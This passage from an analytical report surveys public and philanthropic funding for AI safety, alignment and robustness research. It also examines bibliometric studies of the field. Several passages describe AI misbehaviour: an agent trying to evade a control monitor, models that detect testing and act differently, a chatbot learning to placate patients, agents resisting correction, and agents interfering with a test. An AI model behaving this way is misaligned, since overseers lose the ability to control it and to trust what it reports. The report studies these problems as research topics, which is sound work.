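| European Commission, original topic on explainable and robust AI | Robustness, reliability, safety, explainability, transparency, accountability, fairness | €30 million planned | Cancelled November 2023 |
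| European Commission, replacement topic | The same, now including generative models | €15 million | Open April to September 2024 |
| RobustifAI, a winner under that topic | Technical, operational and user robustness | €9.3 million in total | June 2025 to May 2028 |
| European Commission, generative AI for robotics and industry | Robustness, trustworthiness, safety, cybersecurity | Up to €30 million per project for a foundation model, and at least €10 million for adapting it | Open June to October 2025 |
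| European Commission, assessment of general-purpose AI | Trustworthy and ethical behaviour, reliability, fairness, alignment with human values | Part of the nearly €700 million for GenAI4EU | Open June to October 2025 |
| National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | End-to-end safety, including robustness but not defence against adversaries | $20 million planned, including philanthropic money; $10.9 million in the first round | Deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 |

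## Safety institutes, philanthropists and the priority of alignment

Open Philanthropy helped fund the National Science Foundation's programme because it was concerned about potential risks from advanced AI, but most of the resulting projects were about machines such as cars and power systems. Other funders have built whole programmes around the risks from advanced AI. They start with the harm future AI systems might do and ask which research would make it less likely.

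A funder worried about systems that don't exist yet has to rely on forecasts, theory and small experiments, whereas a science agency can ask applicants to test an existing robot. If the forecasts are wrong, the funder's plans can quickly go out of date.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Its call text, *The Alignment Project* (2025), is about "future models more powerful than any we have today", and argues that current methods of training and controlling AI are probably inadequate for them. It asks two questions:

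- How can we prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten our collective security, even when they attempt them?
- How can we design AI systems that don't attempt such actions?

An AI agent that manages a hospital's records could try to copy them to an outside server. Control research might produce a monitor that blocks the transfer, while alignment research might produce an agent that never tries it.

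Although neither question mentions robustness, the first can't be answered without it, because the monitor must withstand an agent trying to evade it. DARPA faces the same problem with human enemies. Two of the fund's advisers make the connection in statements published by AISI. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, supports provable guarantees because a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure", and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports them because AI is an attractive target for attacks. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, helped prove the guarantee for smoothed image classifiers.

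The fund began with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, so companies that build the models are paying for some of the research on the models' faults.

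AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed them. It chose 60 projects in eight countries, as DSIT announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At most one application in 13 succeeded, compared with one in 44 for the EU's topic on explainable and robust AI. The average grant was about £450,000.

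AISI wanted applicants from outside AI research, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts its questions by academic discipline. Three of the funded projects illustrate the range.

A team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen is studying whether models can tell that they are being tested. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The team plans to publish benchmarks, ways of detecting this awareness from a model's internal activity, and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. The work follows from the finding that o3's apparent improvement after training partly depended on its awareness of being tested.

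LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of it tracks where information on the web comes from and how far to trust it. For example, it might record "a forum user wrote that this tablet is safe" instead of "this tablet is safe". In another part, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible so that it is less likely to deceive anyone.

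The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is memory, because developers can make an AI forget things, which an employer can't do with a person. For example, a hospital chatbot that remembers a patient's complaints about bad news might learn to reassure that patient, which it could not do if it forgot the complaints.

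The fund's future is unclear. In February 2026, AISI and DSIT both announced that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI said on the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason, but the page also lists more than £27 million in first-round awards, roughly all the money the fund had announced.

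### Canada's four grants

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which the research organisation CIFAR runs, is funding four of the Alignment Project's researchers. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, work at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta. Each receives $165,000 for a year, with the option of another year, according to Amii (2026).

Kong is studying emergent misalignment, a term Amii uses more broadly than Betley and colleagues did, to include models that learn to cheat at tasks or gradually move away from their original purpose. Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct such behaviour through further training while the model is in use.

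Jiang's project on robustness and reliability aims to measure errors too rare for ordinary tests to catch, using statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 questions will miss it 99% of the time, but the chatbot will make it about ten times in a million answers to patients.

### Proof before action

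The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs the Alignment Project, also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which started in mid-2024. David Dalrymple designed it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory behind the programme. The paper's 17 authors include Bengio and Jeannette Wing.

They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful AI, because testers may fail to find a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Aircraft and nuclear power plants have to meet a stricter standard, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI in critical roles. In their design, an AI's proposals pass through a gatekeeper:

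1. Engineers build a world model, a mathematical description of what each of the AI's possible outputs would do in the world.
2. People write a safety specification, a precise definition of which effects are acceptable. Ideally they agree on it through public deliberation.
3. The AI proposes an action, a plan or a program.
4. A verifier tries to prove that the proposal meets the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of breaking it is below some limit.
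5. If the proof succeeds, the proposal goes ahead. A monitor then compares events with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over if they differ.

Suppose an AI sets the dose $u$ of a painkiller (the numbers here are invented). The specification is that the level in the patient's blood must not go above 10, and it is now 4. Since patients differ, the world model doesn't predict the exact effect of a dose. It only claims that each unit raises the level by some amount $k$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier therefore has to establish that

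$$4+ku\le 10\quad\text{for every } k\in[0.8,\,1.2],$$

which allows doses up to 5. If the AI proposes 5.5, the verifier rejects it, although that dose would be safe for a patient with $k=1$. A wider range for $k$ is more likely to include every real patient, but it also rules out more doses that would have helped.

Rieder and colleagues' robot shield is a small working example of the same idea, with a model of the world and a rule about collisions. ARIA hoped to apply the idea to much more complicated systems.

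Dalrymple and colleagues also rank methods of verification from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are level 1, and a standard set of tests is level 2. At level 3, a program fills in templates at random to produce more varied tests, which is roughly how TrustGen works. Automated red-teaming is level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it hasn't covered yet.

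### Can anyone specify harm?

Like robot shields, this method is hardest to apply to chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Ensuring this would require an extremely detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use a simpler measure of harm, but a measure that works in normal situations can fail once a capable AI optimises for it.

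The paper's outline of a medical AI is still far from verifiable. The specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. This describes well what a hospital wants, but nobody could run a verifier on it because it is written in ordinary English.

Critics doubt that the method will work outside software. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) recommends being "extremely skeptical" of claims that it will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers had verified a Mars lander's software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the framework has only "moved" the problem, because someone still has to show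 that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

A member of the paper's team answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing mainly that a world model can be accurate without being exact. In the painkiller example, nobody needs to know a patient's value of $k$ as long as it lies within the range. This is a good answer for quantities such as drug levels, where doctors can measure many patients and find a safe range.

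The approach is less convincing for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of people is unlikely to be both highly accurate and understandable, and suggest that the verifier could check a set of possible behaviours instead. For a hospital chatbot, a cautious set would include a patient who misreads the advice and does the opposite. Almost no advice is provably safe for that patient, so the verifier would block nearly everything.

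They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and having the assumptions stated would help an auditor. Their boldest argument is that if AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model that an AI can use may be far too complicated for people to check, and the proposal depends on people being able to trust the model.

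The paper includes a simple calculation of what an imperfect world model does to a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The reply to critics therefore defends proofs that cover short periods, after which the AI must pass verification again or shut down. Starting a new proof every 100 steps doesn't by itself reduce the risk over 1,000 steps. It helps if engineers use the interruptions to find and correct errors in the model.

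### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to fund specialised AI that could write world models and proofs, and then to demonstrate the whole system in physical settings. In November 2025 it cancelled the plan for specialised AI while it was still choosing a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into open-source tools for modelling and verification.

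ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later also dropped the second phase of its physical demonstrations and chose cybersecurity as its main application. The original hope had been to show a safer way of deploying powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a chatbot. That depended on companies not making high-risk models openly available, an assumption that the programme's web page now describes as falsified. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027, now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

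ARIA doesn't list the critics' objections among its reasons. Still, cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty the critics described, because it is easier to specify what software may do than what counts as harmful advice. ARIA has kept physical systems such as energy grids as a later goal.

The new work began with a £20 million funding call in May 2026, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Three to six teams will build critical software and prove that it has certain security properties. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, a separate red team spends a week trying to break the result, and everyone spends the last week reviewing it and choosing the next target. ARIA wants the red team because a proof only covers the specification, and "the specification itself may be incomplete". ARIA has separated builders from testers, as IARPA did in TrojAI.

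AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day. In a more recent test cited by ARIA, language models wrote verified programs from specifications for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. A small, simple program can check each proof, so nobody needs to trust the model that found it.

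However, people still have to trust the specification, which AI may help to write. One open question Ammann lists is how much the programme's tools depend on the AI being "aligned and reliable". The programme was meant to provide safety without solving alignment first, but it may still need some alignment.

By September 2026, the cybersecurity call was still open to building teams, and ARIA had moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" group to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Scaling Trust, a neighbouring programme with nearly £50 million, is meant to help AI agents cooperate securely.

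### Misalignment under an older word

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, also uses the language of trust, but it gives misalignment the most prominent place. The research agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) has three aims:

1. Understand and forecast misalignment. Why do models that have been through safety training still learn goals that fail in new conditions, under pressure or in long conversations?
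2. Develop measurements and remedies that generalise. Tests should predict behaviour in real use, and training should change what a model has learned as well as what it says.
3. Oversee AI that is more capable than its overseers, and reduce the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

The agenda calls misalignment a "unifying lens" and includes robustness to distribution shift among the problems it covers. It connects the two more closely by defining a model's goal as whatever the model reliably steers towards in different contexts, as shown by its behaviour under pressure or distribution shift.

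If nearly all the patients in the training data for the hospital chatbot that tells patients not to worry had minor complaints, "give accurate advice" and "reassure the patient" would usually lead to the same answer. The data then can't show which goal the chatbot has learned, a problem that Schmidt Sciences calls underspecification. Testing the chatbot on a patient with a heart attack would show which one it learned, because the two goals would lead to different answers. On this view, a robustness test is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is aligned. If the hospital had also rewarded the chatbot for high patient ratings, there would be a second problem, misspecification, because the stated objective would itself be wrong.

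In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more, and said it was most interested in the larger ones. Applications closed in May, with decisions due that summer. Schmidt Sciences warned that proposals for new benchmarks would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark is valid, a concern that Ren and colleagues also address in their work on safetywashing.

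The projects Schmidt Sciences has already funded focus less on misalignment than its agenda does. The list in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes projects that a defence agency could also have funded. They cover why attacks on one model also succeed on others, defences against prompt injection, software verification, and "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", where five nines means 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000.

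### Where robustness goes

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt by researchers from many countries to establish priorities that funders could share, though it does not award grants itself. The first edition, in 2025, divided safety research into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. None of these areas is called alignment or robustness, and a project on either could fall under more than one area. The 2026 edition's definition of robustness refers to intended behaviour, which connects robustness to alignment.

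| Body | Main concern | Where robustness goes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Dangerous actions by future AI systems | Part of control, since safeguards must withstand the AI itself |
| Canadian programme, in its grants at Amii | Misaligned behaviour and rare errors | A subject of its own, as failures that ordinary tests miss |
| Safeguarded AI | Proof that AI's outputs meet a specification | Part of the world model, which must allow for every relevant condition |
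| Schmidt Sciences | Misalignment | Part of misalignment, as goals that fail in new conditions |
| Singapore Consensus | Shared priorities for safety research | Intended behaviour that persists when circumstances change |

### The same research under different names?

One way to judge is to ask whether a project could have won money from a different kind of funder. Jiang's work on rare errors would have suited the National Science Foundation, which wanted rigorous evidence about such failures. ARIA is paying for a project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, and DARPA and the European Commission have supported closely related work. In these cases, much the same research goes by different names.

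The ELLIS project is harder to move. A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass all of 30,000 tests and still misbehave once in every 100 real conversations, and running more tests would not help. The safety funders therefore ask applicants to consider that a model may be working against its evaluators, whereas the civil science agencies mostly ask about systems that fail by accident.

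Some projects would be just as hard to move in the other direction. The European Commission's foundation models for factories have to make European industry more competitive, and the Alignment Project would give a proposal no credit for that.

The two groups want much of the same research on rare failures, changed conditions and proofs, but they disagree about what else is urgent. The division is blurred, since the National Science Foundation's call covered some alignment problems and one of the European Commission's topics covered misuse. The difference may also shrink as models improve. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time, so anyone who funds tests of such agents, whatever their reason, now has to plan for the agents interfering with the test.

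## Who does the research and how far funding steers it

Funders' calls for proposals describe what they hope to pay for, but only published papers show what researchers worked on. Counting AI safety papers requires deciding which ones qualify, and this decision can change the total severalfold.

### Two per cent or six?

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023. By its count, the yearly number rose by 312% over the period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

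ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and cooperation between people and machines. Staff labelled articles by hand and used them to develop a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection. The rules normally exclude research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is a research agenda, might not count.

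Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition and found a larger share. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, based on their titles and abstracts. A second pass kept only the papers in which safety or ethics was a main goal. Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), slightly more than ethics, at 6.0%.

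The figures conflict less than they seem to. Silva's share was only 1.5% in 2023, the last year in ETO's estimate. Silva also looked at leading conferences, while ETO covered all kinds of AI research.

Some of the growth since then may come from how Silva defines safety. Silva counts defending an X-ray classifier against attacks as reliability research, but defending a language model against them as safety research. A laboratory that moved its robustness research from classifiers to chatbots would therefore increase the number of safety papers without doing more robustness research.

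Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used different criteria to decide which papers count as safety research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. Of the 2,783 candidates, they kept 383, all of which gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation.

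The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for instance classifiers that stay accurate when some training labels are wrong. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included research on agents that resist correction, as well as the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older engineering work on safety, and that people who doubt the existential risks should feel welcome in the field.

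The search terms made this conclusion more likely. Statisticians call methods that tolerate outliers "robust", so a search for that word was bound to find many papers about them. The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where researchers often discuss existential risk, and it stopped on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in Silva's figures. The review is good evidence that a broad field exists, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of each part.

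Silva and the review use nearly opposite definitions, but both suggest that peer-reviewed research directly about catastrophes is rare. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers Silva counted, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva didn't count workshops, preprints or company reports, which may contain much more of this research.

### Universities publish more, companies are cited more

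Universities publish the most papers. For 2019 to 2024, ETO credits Carnegie Mellon with 646 safety articles and Tsinghua University with 588, compared with 326 for Microsoft and 241 for IBM.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. It found 795 university papers on safety and reliability and 383 company papers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability than any of the six universities, when institutions were credited in proportion to their share of each paper's authors. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22.

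The data helped the companies in some ways. Strauss and colleagues searched for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", which would miss much of the research on certifying image classifiers. They also collected research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from the universities' websites, and the six universities don't include Tsinghua. But their data lack the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and would have put OpenAI further ahead.

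Published papers also understate what companies know. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) finds 80 papers on safe AI development by three leading companies, but warns that companies may withhold results that could help their competitors.

Company and university researchers seem to write fewer AI papers together than random mixing would produce. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found this gap on the preprint server arXiv, and it stayed fairly stable as the field grew. Missing data exaggerated the gap somewhat, since many papers whose authors' employers were at first unknown turned out to be joint work.

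### How separate are safety and ethics?

The best-known claim about collaboration comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics.

Researchers compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, kept conference papers that contained at least one of them, and had a language model check that each paper was relevant. This left 6,442 papers. A paper's score was the share of its matches that came from the safety list, and each author's score was based on the scores of their papers. The network consists of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

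About 51% of these authors had matches from both lists, which is hard to square with a deep divide. The published percentages suggest what happened to them. Let $s$ be the amount of collaboration within safety, $e$ the amount within ethics and $x$ the amount between them. Roytburg and Miller report that

$$\frac{s}{s+x}=0.735 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e}{e+x}=0.682.$$

These give $x\approx 0.361s$ and $e\approx 0.773s$, so the overall share within a field is

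$$\frac{s+e}{s+e+x}\approx\frac{1.773}{2.134}\approx 83.1\%,$$

exactly the published figure. The calculation therefore seems to have no separate place for mixed authors, and must either leave them out or assign them to one side. With the same amounts of collaboration but randomly matched partners, about 51% would still stay within a field.

The method also makes co-authors look alike. It gives a paper's score to everyone who wrote it, so two people who share all their papers are always assigned to the same field. Roytburg and Miller tested their results by shuffling the authors' labels, but this doesn't remove the effect.

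Their evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker still. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are assigned at random. Most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors.

Silva compared how the two studies classified the papers they share. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva's first pass put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the boundary of safety is much less settled than that of ethics.

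Safety and ethics papers do differ in what they discuss. In Silva's data, 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. No safety abstract names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the definitions partly cause this, because they classify most research on social bias as ethics. Silva therefore also recorded each abstract's vocabulary regardless of its category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in terms of safety.

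Some of those papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. Like over-refusal, these harms are side effects of safety measures, and a safety team that reads only its own field's papers could easily miss them.

### Making the agenda teachable

Long surveys have helped to make this scattered research easier to learn, and a newcomer can cite one of them for a whole field. The 2025 Singapore Consensus has more than 80 authors, and the guidelines and test suite from Yue Huang's team have dozens. But with so many specialists involved, it may be easier to add another property to the list than to decide which ones matter most.

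Some conferences now focus on the subject too. Roytburg and Miller's data include one on secure and trustworthy machine learning, as well as workshops whose papers appeared in the official proceedings. They praise IASEAI, a newer conference on safe and ethical AI, for bringing the safety and ethics communities together, but note that its call for papers still tends to put the two in separate tracks. Workshops can cover new topics before the main conferences do, so Silva's count, which excludes workshops, may reflect those topics late.

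On 2 December 2025, Yue Huang taught the tutorial on trustworthy generative models at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Mexico City. The planned panel had members from Northwestern, Stanford, IBM Research and the Allen Institute for AI. Huang divided the subject into background, principles, foundations and open challenges.

The tutorial's abstract argues that trustworthiness can't remain a "patch after the failure" and must become a science. In the slides, Huang explains that this science would study the mechanisms inside models, what causes their behaviour and how to measure their failures. Most benchmarks contribute only to measuring failures. Research that traces bad behaviour to features inside a model, such as OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, comes closer to covering all three.

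The vocabulary still needs work. The slides call a model that gives in to a jailbreak "under-aligned" and one that refuses harmless requests "over-aligned", which treats alignment as a degree of caution. If alignment means doing what developers or users intend, a chatbot that won't explain how to stop a computer program is misaligned rather than over-aligned. To make this a science, researchers would have to settle which of these meanings they are measuring.

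### Who asks the questions first?

This agenda may have arisen because public programmes set the questions and researchers answer them, or because universities follow the methods and failures that first appear at companies. Comparing the dates of funding calls and research offers a rough test, because a call can't have caused work that came before it.

| Public call | Date | What already existed |
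|---|---|---|
| DARPA's GARD | February 2019 | Robust training by Mądry and colleagues (2017) |
| National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) |
| IARPA's BENGAL | August 2023 | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| European Commission's rewritten topic on explainable and robust AI | April 2024 | ChatGPT and its many successors |
| DARPA's AI Quantified | June 2024 | Certification of large image classifiers by Cohen and colleagues (2019) |
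| AISI's Alignment Project | July 2025 | Preference training of InstructGPT (2022) |

In every row, the funder took up a problem or method that researchers or companies had already made prominent. The European Commission even cancelled a finished topic because generative AI had made it outdated.

The number of papers also grew too early for the newer funding calls to explain it. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. RobustifAI didn't begin until June 2025, and AISI announced its 60 projects in February 2026. The National Science Foundation had funded projects earlier, but only 11. Older grants may well have paid for many of the new papers, since professors can often redirect general funding to a new subject. If so, public money supported the change, but funders didn't choose its direction.

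The topics changed as the second account predicts. In 2020, 56% of Silva's safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, while the share about attacking, testing or restricting models had risen from 18% to 60%. Silva links this shift to the spread of chat models. Company products and data also appear throughout the university research. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used Anthropic's dataset to study preference training, the Monash group erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, and Huang's tutorial uses jailbreaks of ChatGPT to introduce the failures of generative models.

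But researchers outside a company can also discover failures in its products. Wei and colleagues, who explained why jailbreaks work, were at Berkeley. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment from outside the large AI companies, and OpenAI's researchers then investigated its cause. Cohen and colleagues developed their certification method at a university, years before chatbots were popular.

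Public bodies had more influence on how people describe and test the models. The European and American lists of trustworthy properties came before most academic benchmarks with similar headings. IARPA required teams to undergo independent tests, and the National Science Foundation required evidence about whole systems. Both requirements could change how a laboratory works on a problem it would have chosen anyway. Research also influenced funders, as when progress in general-purpose models led ARIA to change its plans.

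### When the official words changed

In 2025, the British and US governments dropped "safety", a word that funding applicants had learned to use, from the names of their AI institutes. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

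Between the two, in March, the magazine *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the American institute's outside partners. In them, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Those instructions probably had little direct effect on grants. They were part of a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment with its partners but can't pay them. An indirect effect is plausible, since a researcher who hopes for federal money has reason to avoid words the government has just deleted.

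British funding for alignment research grew after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, its largest effort to fund alignment research elsewhere. The new name clearly didn't prevent this, but it can't be given credit for it either. The institute's decision not to focus on bias may matter more than its name. That decision puts bias outside the institute's main work, roughly where Silva's definition of safety puts it, and the Alignment Project's two questions don't mention bias either.

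It is too early to judge from publications. Research focused on race made up 5 to 7% of Silva's ethics papers every year, including 2025, but much of the research published that year must have begun before the changes. A better test would compare successful applications from before and after 2025, and ideally the rejected ones too.

### Relabelled research

If official terminology affects who gets funded, researchers have an incentive to relabel old projects. The early publications from one RobustifAI partner may be an example, since they mostly continue its older work on formal methods.

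Silva's figures give a rough idea of how loosely researchers use the safety label. The first pass found 3,172 papers that seemed to be about safety, but safety was a side issue in 31% of them. For ethics the figure was 19%. These figures may overstate the problem, since the first pass kept doubtful papers on purpose. The judgement of what counts as a side issue was also the least reliable in the study, and a second model often gave a different answer. Silva also found that safety became more central to the papers as the field grew, whereas widespread opportunistic relabelling should have made it less central.

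Researchers can also reply that old methods are often what a new problem needs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh regard the continuity with older safety engineering as a strength, and a verification expert who turns to generative models brings skills that few chatbot developers have. This is a good defence if the expert does turn to generative models. A shield for a robot is useful research, but mentioning chatbots in the grant application doesn't make it research on chatbots. Funders can check by asking for at least one result on a generative model, which would take an honest applicant very little effort.

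### Does company money compromise independent research?

Relabelling mostly wastes money, but dependence on companies could bias the findings. OpenAI and other developers are among the backers of the Alignment Project, for example. Researchers may hesitate to embarrass a sponsor, or may need its permission to use an unreleased model. Strauss and colleagues write that partnerships between companies and universities typically restrict access tightly and require the company's approval before publication.

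They also argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from problems in products already on sale. By their count, only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and false information. After adjusting for authorship, they found 9 papers on medicine from companies and 53 from universities. The search relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentions only doctors and patients.

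But the universities' share was only 6%. If commercial incentives were the main cause, the difference would probably be larger. University researchers may neglect these subjects because they can't see how people use commercial chatbots. A hospital's patients might ask a chatbot about chest pain thousands of times a month, but only the hospital and the chatbot's developer would have the records. Strauss and colleagues therefore want companies to give independent researchers protected access to such data, which would probably help research on deployed products more than another grant would.

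Defenders of company funding can point out that a government institute ran the Alignment Project's selection and outside experts reviewed the proposals. Pooling money from many backers also makes it harder for any one of them to punish an unwelcome result. Companies have also published findings against their own interest. For example, OpenAI helped show that some of o3's apparent improvement might disappear when the model is not being tested.

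Pooling protects a project once it has a grant, but it doesn't help research that falls outside the fund's scope. The Alignment Project is about future models, so it probably wouldn't fund a study of how today's chatbots affect patients, whoever chose the winners. This focus need not come from company influence, since AISI has its own reasons to worry about future models. But it suits the companies, and a field that relied mainly on such funds could neglect their current products even if nobody suppressed a result.

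Other funders have preferences too, and researchers don't always share them. Schmidt Sciences, whose agenda now puts misalignment first, was the main supporter of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, which argued for a much broader view of safety. This one example doesn't rule out an effect of funding, and Strauss and colleagues couldn't test for one because they compared authors by employer rather than sponsor. A proper test would compare the conclusions of similar studies with and without company money, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.
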